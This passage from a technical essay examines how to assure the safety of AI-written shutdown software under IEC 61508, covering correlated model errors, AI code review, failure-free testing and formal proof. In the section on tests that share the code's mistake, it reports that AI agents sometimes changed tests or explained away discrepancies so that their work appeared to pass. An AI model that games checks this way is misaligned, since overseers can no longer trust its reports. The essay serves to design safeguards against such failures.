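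| Any other | 96% | 0 | 0 |

Each method fails on 1.2 percent of demands on average, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The true probability is 2 × 10⁻³. This is much better than the 5.2 × 10⁻³ for two programs by the same model, but the covariance is still positive, because both authors find the two unusual kinds of demand harder than the ordinary ones. If the two values of 0.1 were zero, the programs would never fail together and the covariance would be negative. For the pair to do as well as independent programs, it is therefore not enough for the authors to have different strengths, and each has to be reliable on the demands where the other is weak.

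The same formula applies to an author and a reviewer. Let θ_A be the chance that the author makes a particular mistake and θ_B the chance that the reviewer overlooks it. The covariance is positive if the author tends to make the mistakes that the reviewer tends to miss.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly people's and models' errors correlate on safety software. *EstRTL* estimates that about half of the models' circuit errors would be highly improbable for a human engineer. That is encouraging if a person and a model each write a version, but less so if a person reviews the model's work, because the reviewer may not think to look for such errors. An engineer and a model working from the same requirement can also misread it in the same way, for example by taking 12 bar as gauge pressure when absolute pressure was meant.

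### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked each model for one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these programs never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

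Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems, so changing the language or the vendor did not reliably change where a program failed.

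Majority voting still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues see this as strong support for N-version programming with agents, which is fair if the alternative is to pick one program at random. For a reactor with two channels, however, the important figure is how often both programs in a pair fail on the same input. A group of three fails when at least two of its members do, so the average of 131 implies between 44 and 131 joint failures for an average pair. Both programs in a pair therefore fail together about three to nine times less often than a single program fails.

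The students' programs failed more often individually than the agents' programs did, but pairs of student programs failed together less often than pairs of agent programs. This comparison is based on one specification and largely on one mistake about circles, so another task could reverse it.

### Different models, similar errors

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of programming tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24 percent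 of the possible gain. Telling a model to be creative made almost no difference.

Programs from different models also looked less alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two C++ programs for the same problem averaged 0.76 if one model wrote both and 0.55 if two models did. But an assessor should not rely on appearance. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from the same misconception. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a problem for a shutdown function, because the dangerous demands are often the unusual ones.

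Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failure patterns, but they did not test the largest models. Results on multiple-choice questions point the other way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one set, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if different companies had built them.

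Some of this agreement could arise because some wrong answers are especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how different 38 models were by compressing their texts together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.17 for shared wrong answers and the most different pairs scored 0.09. A project could use such a measure to choose a second model, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain.

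Adding more models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often chose the same wrong answer.

### Models as reviewers

Reviewing is a different task from writing, so a model might catch a mistake it would have made itself. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's without being able to run the code, and had to return a final version.

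| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 repaired most of its own faulty programs, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Claude repaired a few more of them, but it was also the better programmer. For Claude's ten faulty programs, an outside reviewer did no better than Claude itself, though ten is too few for a firm conclusion. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 programs that had been correct (last column), so a reviewing model should report faults rather than edit the approved text.

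Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second review should come from a different model. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, each in a new conversation, found 43 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 57 percent. But this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors are also a weak test of whether a writer and reviewer miss the same mistakes, because the model that wrote the material did not make these errors by itself.

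Models also report faults that do not exist. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), detailed instructions can make this worse. An engineer who has to work through many false alarms has less attention left for real faults.

### Tests that share the code's mistake

Tests can have the same problem if a model writes both the program and the expected results. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 engineering programs that failed an outside evaluation after AI agents had checked their own work. In 71 of them, the program and its check shared an error or an unproven assumption. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. In another 30, the agent changed the test or explained away the discrepancy.

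How well a model's tests detect faults seems to depend heavily on what the model is shown before it writes them. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), fault detection was 14 percent when models wrote tests after faulty code, significantly lower than when they wrote the tests independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 3 percent of tests exposed the bug when the model was given the buggy code. Many of the other tests counted the faulty behaviour as correct.

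Using a different model to write the tests may matter less. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) compared tests that models wrote for code repairs. Tests from the model that had made the repair let through 16 percent of wrong repairs on average, and tests from other models let through 19 percent, probably because some models write better tests than others. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate testing agent helps only if it does not inherit the author's interpretation, for instance by reading the author's code or reasoning. For the reactor, the tester should therefore receive the hazard analysis and the requirements but not the program.

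Such tests still need a human check. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined test suites that four models had written from the specification alone. A correct program written by a person passed only 30 to 56 percent of the suites, depending on the model. A team that trusted the other suites would have changed a program that was already correct.

### What human checkers can do

Careful code review is slow. A common rule of thumb for formal inspection is 100 to 200 lines an hour, although the rate varies with the language and the difficulty of the code. At that rate, each reader needs 15 to 30 hours for a 3,000-line controller program, spread over several days because concentration fades. A model can write the program in minutes. If managers schedule the review to match that speed, the engineers will only skim the code.

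Even with enough time, people who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and stop looking for other evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more confident in it. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the code is correct.

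Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, applies this concern to hazard analysis. Suppose that a model drafts a list of hazards and an engineer reviews it. Siddique expects four effects:

- The draft shapes the engineer's idea of what counts as a hazard.
- The engineer spends most of the time checking listed hazards and little time looking for missing ones.
- The engineer doubts any hazard that the model did not mention.
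- Management shortens the schedule because the draft arrived so quickly.

Siddique's formula gives the share of hazards that the two find together:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × s × q_h

Here q_AI is the share of hazards the model finds, q_h is the share the engineer would find alone, and s is the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains after the four effects. Siddique sets the effects at 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to give an s of about 0.1. With q_AI = 0.65 and q_h = 0.85, Q is 0.68, so the engineer finds 68 percent of hazards with the model's help, down from 85 percent alone.

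That fall is a calculation from assumed values, which Siddique states nobody has measured in safety work. The rule that the effects multiply is also an assumption. The paper mistakenly gives 74 percent as the share of hazards a model must find before this arrangement matches the engineer alone, but the formula gives 84 percent.

The theory rests on studies of automation, though not of hazard analysis. In one field experiment that Siddique cites, AI help lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The formula is useful even without the assumed effects. If the model finds 65 percent of hazards, the engineer must keep about two thirds of their own ability for the arrangement to break even. A company could test whether its engineers do so by removing known hazards from old analyses and checking how many the engineers find.

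The order of work is easier to change than the reviewer's psychology. If the engineer lists the hazards before using the model to look for gaps, Siddique's assumed values give 90 percent. This figure is no better supported than the 68 percent, but the same order also suits an assessor who uses a model.

### Can two generated channels count as independent?

Under the standard's rule for combining elements, two SC 2 programs can count as SC 3 if they are sufficiently independent. The rule does not quantify "sufficiently", but each higher level allows a tenth of the failures. A reasonable test is therefore whether the pair fails at most a tenth as often as one program, meaning that when one fails, the other fails with it no more than one time in ten.

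The students' programs would have passed this test on average, since when one program failed, a second failed with it about one time in fifty. The agents' programs would have narrowly failed it at best, since their rate was at least one in nine. These are averages for one task, and individual pairs may differ, but they are reason enough to put the burden of proof on the supplier.

An assessor should refuse the extra level if one model wrote both programs, even in separate conversations and for different makes of controller. Using two models from different companies is better, but that alone does not justify the extra level. The system's supplier would also have to remove the other shared sources of error. Separate people should derive the two sets of requirements from the hazard analysis, and neither model should be given the other's code, tests or explanations.

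After freezing both programs, the supplier can run them through the same simulated accidents and count how often both fail to respond. This measures the actual pair, which matters more to the owner than an average over possible pairs. But the simulation has to include the rare demands. Two programs with the same noise filter would both pass a million slow pressure rises, yet the filter might make both miss a rare, fast one.

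A simple pressure switch wired directly to the reactor's shutdown valve may be an easier solution. It contains no program, so it cannot share a programming mistake with the AI-written channel. Someone could still set it to the wrong pressure, but an engineer can check one setting far more thoroughly than a second generated program.

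## What failure-free testing and service history can show

Engineers can test how a program behaves even when they cannot agree how far to trust its author or reviewers. If the reactor's shutdown program has responded correctly to thousands of realistic pressure rises, that is evidence in its favour whether a person or a model wrote it. Simple arithmetic gives the number of demands needed, but some common ways of using code-writing models make the arithmetic invalid.

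### Counting demands

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of demands, and the demands are independent of each other. It passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ if p is small. For confidence C that the failure probability is below p, the tester chooses n so that a program exactly at the limit would pass with probability of at most 1 − C:

n ≥ −ln(1 − C) ÷ p

The numerator is about 3 for 95 percent confidence and 4.6 for 99 percent. The reactor's shutdown may fail on at most 5 × 10⁻³ of demands, so 95 percent confidence requires about 600 demands without a failure. At 0.2 demands a year, that would take 3,000 years. Even fifty identical plants running in parallel would need 60 years, so the demands have to be simulated.

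A simulation tests the program but not whether the valve rusts. The hardware already accounts for most of the permitted failures, so the program itself may fail on no more than about 1 demand in 700. This raises the number of failure-free tests needed to about 2,100.

For a function in continuous use, the tester counts hours instead of demands. Showing that the function meets a limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure, which is 34,000 years for one device or three and a half years for 10,000 devices. The reactor's owner cannot count hours this way, because years of normal pressure do not test how the program handles a rise.

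*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* argues, against some engineers, that statistics can apply to software failures even though they are systematic. It represents each demand on the program as a ball in an urn, white if the program passes and black if it fails. The colours are fixed, but the next ball drawn is unpredictable because the plant determines which demand comes next. The paper reports that assessors have used such methods successfully on protection software for British nuclear power stations. Daniels and Tudor consider this kind of modelling flawed. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples break the conditions the model requires.

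### The table in Annex D

Annex D of Part 7 gives the history needed for each level. These figures come from IEC (2000), the first edition of that part:

| SIL | Demands without failure, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% | Hours without failure, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
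| 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

IEC uses the strict end of each band. SIL 2 allows a failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻², and 3,000 demands are enough to support 10⁻³. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* obtains the same 30 million hours for SIL 2 in the 2010 edition. The paper suggests IEC may have wanted one component to account for only a tenth of the failures allowed for the whole safety function.

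Other papers use the less strict end of each SIL band, which cuts the required failure-free hours or demands by a factor of ten. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) does this in its tables, and *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) gives 300,000 hours for SIL 1 instead of 3 million. For the reactor's program, this approach would require 300 demands, which would support a claim of 1 failure in 100 demands, seven times the program's limit. A project that knows its own limit should put that into the formula instead of using the table.

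The annex mainly concerns software that already exists. According to the Part 4 definition quoted in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), an element is proven in use if its record shows that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that uses it to achieve its required level. This is the basis of Route 2S. IEC suggests that software developed to SIL 1 could reach SIL 2 after enough successful operation. A program that a model wrote with modest care could in principle reach a higher SIL in the same way.

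A contributor to the System Safety mailing list reports, in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, that most people involved think it implausible that companies have enough data of sufficient quality to support a proven-in-use claim, even for SIL 2. TS 61508-3-1 (IEC, 2016), a ten-page specification for such claims about existing software, covers only SIL 1 and 2.

In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, another post to the list, Ladkin describes almost universal agreement that Annex D "is not enough" and much disagreement about what to add. In 2016 he set up a German committee to work on the problem, but it broke up. For Edition 3, IEC has revised the annex with new wording, explanations and examples.

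### Realistic demands, a reliable judge and a fresh start

Annex D of IEC 61508 sets conditions for counting failure-free test runs. Test demands must have the same distribution as real demands, the runs must be independent, and the tester must have an adequate way to detect failures.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the input distribution must be identical, not just similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that is triggered by a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurred in the recorded service, so the software looks faultless. If it occurs occasionally in the new application, the software fails each time.

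Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, doubts that anyone could show that an operating system's past and future use match, because it probably never receives the same sequence of inputs twice between start-up and shutdown. Yet IEC calls the method particularly appropriate for operating systems. His criticism of IEC is fair, but an exact match is too strict a requirement if it means that the same inputs must recur. The reactor will never repeat a pressure curve exactly either. Only the frequency of each kind of demand has to match, and a small mismatch has a limited effect. If a fraction d of future demands are of kinds missing from the tests, the failure probability can rise by at most about d. For a limit of 1 in 700, d has to be well below 1 in 700, and an engineer needs good plant data to claim that.

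The demands can also change while the software stays the same. Schäbe and Braband describe the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the early record was misleadingly good. In their other example, engineers reused navigation software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. The new rocket had greater sideways acceleration, and the software crashed on the first flight in 1996.

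Test runs are independent only if each starts from the same state. The noise filter in the reactor's program remembers the previous reading, so a single reading cannot count as a run. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a similar function that watches for fast temperature rises, and show that the method still works if the tester treats the whole series of readings as one demand. For the reactor, one test is therefore a complete pressure curve, and the tester resets the controller before the next.

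A judge that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of tests needed. But if the judge shares the program's mistake, no number of tests will reveal it. The tester can avoid this by checking whether the valve closed in time to keep the simulated vessel's pressure below the safe limit, instead of judging the program's outputs.

Service records seldom come with such a reliable way to detect failures. Analog Devices points out that redundancy can hide failures and that users tolerate glitches without reporting them. It also notes that devices counted as operating may be spares in a storeroom.

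### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that testing such software directly would take impractically long. They also rejected two apparent shortcuts. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from failures observed as developers remove faults, still need too much testing. Redundant versions of the software would very rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but nobody could confirm that independence by experiment at such low failure rates.

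Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for a time t without failing will survive a further time s with probability t ÷ (t + s). After 100,000 hours without a failure, it has only an even chance of surviving the next 100,000. For a 99 percent chance, the failure-free record has to be 99 times as long as the period ahead. In a talk on statistical evaluation, Ladkin (2016) illustrates the problem with airliner flight control, for which the manufacturer would need data from a fleet's whole operating life.

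The reactor is a much easier case because only about six demands are expected in 30 years. If every failure probability seemed equally plausible beforehand, a program that has passed 2,100 tests has a 99.7 percent chance of handling all six. The 1993 results pose the biggest problem for continuous functions at the higher levels, where the owner has to predict behavior over millions of hours.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

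Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95 percent confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the claim is true, but the test alone doesn't support that. It shows only that a program whose failure rate is at the claimed limit would pass at most 5 percent of the time. If nearly all the programs tested are bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

The assessor needs a prior belief to get a probability for the program itself. Littlewood and Wright, in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, note that assessors already combine test results, often informally, with their view of the development process and experience of similar systems. A full Bayesian calculation requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can supply honestly.

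Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the program has no dangerous fault, for example because the team specified and reviewed it well. The calculation then assumes the worst about the remaining cases, namely that every faulty program is only just over the limit p, where tests have the most trouble catching it. After n passes, the probability that the program meets the limit is at least:

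θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For the reactor's program, with p at 1 in 700, this gives:

| Belief before testing that the program has no dangerous fault | Confidence after 2,100 passes | Passes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3,600 |
| 50% | 95% | 2,060 |
| 80% | 99% | 1,090 |
| 90% | 99% | 520 |

An assessor who does not believe a program can be faultless can use a small failure probability instead. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the program fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, the required number of passes rises from 520 to about 560.

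The value of θ comes from judgement, so an engineer who wants fewer tests can simply claim to be more confident. Compliance with SC 2 can't justify that confidence, because nobody has data linking that grade to a probability of faultless code. An assessor may also count the same evidence twice, by raising θ because of good test results and then entering those results in the formula. The method is conservative only about the prior, so it doesn't protect against unrealistic demands or a poor judge.

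The method errs on the safe side by treating every faulty program as if it were just over the limit, and the assessor doesn't have to invent detailed beliefs. Others may still find it too pessimistic, because some faulty programs fail far more often than that. The filter, for example, makes the shutdown fail on 1 demand in 50, so a few hundred realistic tests would almost certainly expose it.

AI generation could make θ less arbitrary. A company can have a model write several hundred shutdown programs, put a random sample through its normal reviews, and then test the approved ones heavily to see how many still contain dangerous faults. Commissioning that many programs from engineers would be far too expensive. The result would give θ a measured basis, though only for that model, kind of task and review process.

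### Regenerated code starts again from zero

IEC 61508 allows a project to combine service records from several sites only if the software version is identical. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes how this limits learned components, since retraining changes the binary file and a claim based on earlier service history no longer holds. Schäbe and Braband apply the same principle to bug fixes, so engineers usually have to treat a fixed component as a different one.

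A program written by a model can build up a record of failure-free operation like any other, provided that engineers freeze the code. The record belongs to the program, so it stays valid even if the provider withdraws the model. But if a supplier has the model generate a new version whenever a requirement changes slightly, the record restarts from zero each time. The same rule applies to handwritten code, but a small edit leaves most of the code unchanged, which gives reviewers some basis for arguing that the earlier record is still relevant.

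Because generating code costs little, suppliers are also tempted to tailor it to each plant. A supplier that installs the same program at fifty plants can combine their service records. If the model writes a separate program for each plant, the supplier has fifty short records of different programs. Together these give some evidence of the model's average performance, but each plant's owner needs evidence about the program installed there.

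### The best of a thousand

The formula assumes that the tester chose the program without looking at the test results. That assumption fails when someone generates many programs with a code-writing model and keeps one that passes the tests. This is a natural way to use such a model, and Chen and colleagues did it with five programs at a time.

Take a program that fails on 1 percent of demands, twice the limit for the whole shutdown. It passes 600 tests with probability 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, so a pass by one such program would be a remarkable fluke. Now suppose that the model writes 1,000 programs that are all this bad, with faults in different places. The probability that at least one passes is:

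1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9

The supplier will probably find a program that passes all 600 tests even though it fails on 1 demand in 100. An assessor who sees only that program and its test results will place an unjustified 95 percent confidence in it.

If the programs share a fault, they tend to pass or fail together, so there is less chance that one passes by luck. Models do repeat their mistakes, so the chance for a real set of candidates is probably between 0.0024 and 0.9. With five candidates, it is at most about 0.012, which is tolerable.

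An assessor who knows the number of candidates, m, can correct for the selection. Each candidate then has to pass about ln(m ÷ 0.05) ÷ p tests. For 1,000 candidates and the limit p = 5 × 10⁻³, that is about 2,000 tests instead of 600. A simulator can easily run that many. The correction holds even if the faults overlap, but only if the model wrote every candidate without any information about the tests.

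Correcting for the number of candidates doesn't work if the model is given the test results and fits its code to them, because that number then no longer measures how far the model has adapted to the tests.

### Tests that the model has never seen

The remedy is to freeze one program and then draw new demands at random. The model cannot have adapted to demands that did not exist when it wrote the code, and the supplier cannot have selected the program for passing them. A program that fails on 1 percent of demands again has only a 0.0024 chance of passing 600 tests, however many candidates came before it.

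This works only once, because if the program fails and the team repairs it and reruns the same tests, those tests are no longer hidden. Fresh tests for each attempt solve that problem, but a team that keeps submitting bad programs will still eventually get one through by chance. The tester therefore has to count attempts and require more tests each time. For example, the tester can allow a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly accepting a program at the limit on the first attempt, 1.25 percent on the second, and keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 5 percent. For a limit of 5 × 10⁻³, the first attempt then takes about 740 tests, and each further attempt takes about 140 more than the one before.

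The project team must log every attempt, including failed ones. An assessor should ask for this log before looking at the successful run.

Hidden tests also protect only against adaptation to particular demands. A model that can read the simulator's code may write a program that suits the simulator. For instance, if the simulator produces only smooth pressure curves, the program may fail on the jagged ones from a real sensor, and new random curves from the same simulator won't reveal the fault. The team should keep the simulator away from the model too, and include some recorded curves from real plants in the tests.

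### What cheap simulation adds

If a simulated pressure rise takes one minute on the controller, 2,100 tests take 35 hours. The 300,000 demands that Annex D lists for SIL 4 would take about seven months on one controller, or two days on a hundred. The number of tests is therefore no longer the main difficulty for functions that act on demand.

The main difficulty is how well the simulator represents the plant. Suppose that 2 percent of real pressure rises are fast enough to defeat the noise filter, but the simulator produces such a rise only once in 5,000 runs. The dangerous program then has about a two in three chance of passing all 2,100 tests. Running ten times as many tests would almost certainly expose it, but only because the simulator sometimes produces a fast rise.

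Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. Fault-finding tests concentrate on difficult cases, so their pass rate does not estimate the failure rate. In a study of nine IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use, so removing a hundred of them would prevent fewer failures than removing one that causes a failure every five years. A team that can simulate many demands can do both kinds of testing. It can also test rare, dangerous demands more often than they occur and then weight the results by their true frequency. For example, half of the reactor's tests could be fast rises, provided that someone knows how common these are.

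Testing every combination of inputs becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Annex D of IEC 61508 gives the example of a shutdown that depends on two variables and has to respond correctly to within 1 percent of each measuring range. That takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 evenly spread tests. A program that bases its decision on five successive pressure readings has five variables, so the same spacing requires 10¹⁰ tests, which would take about 19,000 years at one a minute.

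## What machine-checked proof can show

A mathematical proof can cover all 10¹⁰ of those tests, and every combination of readings between them, without anyone running the program. Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. The engineer first writes the property as a formal specification, which is a statement in a language with exact rules.

For the reactor, the engineer might start from this sentence: if the pressure exceeds the limit for two scans in a row, the valve output is off by the next scan. Switching the output off closes the valve. Let H(k) mean that the pressure is above 12 bar in scan k, and Off(k) that the output is off in scan k. For every k:

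H(k) and H(k + 1) → Off(k + 2)

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The formula rules out a program that switches the output off in scan k + 1 and on again in scan k + 2. A careless reader might think the English sentence allows such a program.

### Four lines for a checker

Suppose the program sets a flag called Trip after two high readings and keeps the output off while the flag is set. Three facts about the code then hold for every k:

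- Fact A: H(k) and H(k + 1) → Trip(k + 1)
- Fact B: Trip(k) → Trip(k + 1)
- Fact C: Trip(k) → Off(k)

The proof takes four lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H(k) and H(k + 1) | Assumption |
| 2 | Trip(k + 1) | Line 1 and fact A |
| 3 | Trip(k + 2) | Line 2 and fact B |
| 4 | Off(k + 2) | Line 3 and fact C |

A proof checker compares each line with what the cited fact allows, and accepts this proof. If someone deletes line 3 and derives line 4 directly from line 2, the checker rejects the proof, because fact C then gives only Off(k + 1). The comparison doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a language model's proof gets the same result as an identical one by a professor.

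If the design also has a reset button that clears the flag, fact B holds only while nobody presses the button, so line 3 fails. The failed proof points to a real fault, because an operator could reopen the valve while the pressure is still high.

Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be fairly small. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, this trusted part is called the kernel. Dafny and Verus, which *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts with Lean, rely instead on an automatic solver, which tries to complete the proof using hints the programmer adds to the code.

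A model checker goes through every state the program can reach, so nobody has to write a proof. A program that remembers three yes-or-no values and one reading with 4,096 possible values has at most 32,768 states. Trying every possible next reading from each state takes about 134 million steps, which is easy for a computer.

If the program contains the dangerous noise filter, the model checker will report a counterexample, such as successive readings of 9, 13, 17 and 21 bar, where the filter discards each jump and the valve stays open. The tool finds this case no matter how rarely it occurs in service. But each additional variable multiplies the number of states, which helps explain why formal checks can time out on larger controller programs.

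### Where IEC 61508 gives credit

Edition 2 recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4. Escher Technologies' *Embedded Software Development and Verification to IEC 61508 with Formal Methods*, a vendor's page, reports these ratings in the tables for requirements, architecture and detailed design. The verification table lists formal proof separately. The reactor's SIL 2 program could therefore comply without proof.

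In *IEC Technical Specification on Formal Methods*, Ladkin (2018) complained that Edition 2 of IEC 61508 does not define formal methods or give guidance on how, where or for what to use them. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) imagined a summer intern who proves that a design meets its requirements. The company can then claim to have used formal methods, but the intern may have misstated the requirements, or the engineers may have changed the design afterwards. Ladkin wanted developers to show that the software has particular properties instead of just reporting that they used a method.

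IEC took up this idea in TS 61508-3-2, a technical specification published in August 2024. Its central concept is the assurance point, which IEC defines as two pieces of software or documentation and a mathematically provable property of the pair. For example, the pair could be the shutdown's design and its source code, and the property could be that the code fulfils the design.

Clauses 5 to 9 cover the same five subjects as Ladkin's 2011 proposals. The middle column below describes those proposals. The reactor examples are invented.

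| Subject of the clause | What Ladkin proposed that developers show | Example for the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Formal safety requirements specification | The requirements are unambiguous, consistent and relatively complete | They settle what a reset does at high pressure |
| Formal architecture or design specification | The design fulfils the requirements | Two high readings lead to a trip in the design |
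| Choice of the executable source code level | The source code fulfils the design | The controller program sets the flag as designed |
| Compilation to object code | The object code fulfils the source code | The compiled program switches the same output off |
| Run-time errors and exceptions | Such errors do not contribute to dangerous failures | A number too large for its storage cannot stop the program |

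Relative completeness means that the requirements exclude every dangerous behaviour that their vocabulary can express. If they mention a reset and a pressure limit, they must cover a reset while the pressure is above the limit. They cannot exclude a blocked sensor pipe if they have no term for one. *Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) argued for checks of this kind because most errors in critical systems arise in the requirements, but Edition 2 did not require anyone to check the requirements for consistency or completeness.

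In the 2025 draft of Edition 3, IEC refers to the requirements of TS 61508-3-2 in Parts 3 and 7. It also clarifies the requirements for formal methods in every phase of the software lifecycle.

### Replacing other techniques

TS 61508-3-2 is written mainly for software that developers are already building under Part 3, so a proof adds to the usual work. Its scope clause states that successful use of "some or all" of the assurance points increases the software's systematic capability, but not how many points would raise a program from SC 2 to SC 3. The supplier and the assessor therefore have to agree on how much systematic capability the proof adds.

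A proof can still replace a particular technique if the assessor agrees. A proof that no calculation can overflow is a good reason to omit tests that look only for overflow, but a poor reason to omit traceability or a review of the requirements. According to *Collected stopgap measures*, a post to the System Safety mailing list, assessors can be expected to check the tables for such items as well as for formal proof.

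Ladkin considered routine testing essential for the most dependable systems even where developers use formal methods. Tests on the real controller exercise the compiler, processor and wiring together, none of which a proof about source code covers.

IEC notes that a complete proof may be too complex for an assessor to check reliably. This complexity matters less if a machine can check the proof. The assessor should ask for the proof files and run the checker personally, then use the time saved to read the specification.

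### What models could prove in 2026

Verified code generation requires a model to write code and a proof that the code meets a specification. In some benchmarks the model also writes the specification. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) tested these skills separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in the general-purpose language Rust. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested, scored 98 percent on code, 57 percent on specifications and 14 percent on proofs. It succeeded at all three together on 7 percent of the problems.

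By October, proofs for this benchmark were no longer difficult. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the code and specifications of 1,007 problems into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem in Verus, while Claude could revise its Lean proofs repeatedly. But in Verus, Claude proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. In both studies, the models that wrote proofs received the specification and the code.

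Other benchmarks show similar strength on separate proofs:

- *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis from May, reports that the best model restored the missing proof hints in about 89 percent of Dafny programs.
- *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), from October, tested agents on 100 Lean proof tasks from existing software projects. Standard coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI solved 93 to 100 of them.

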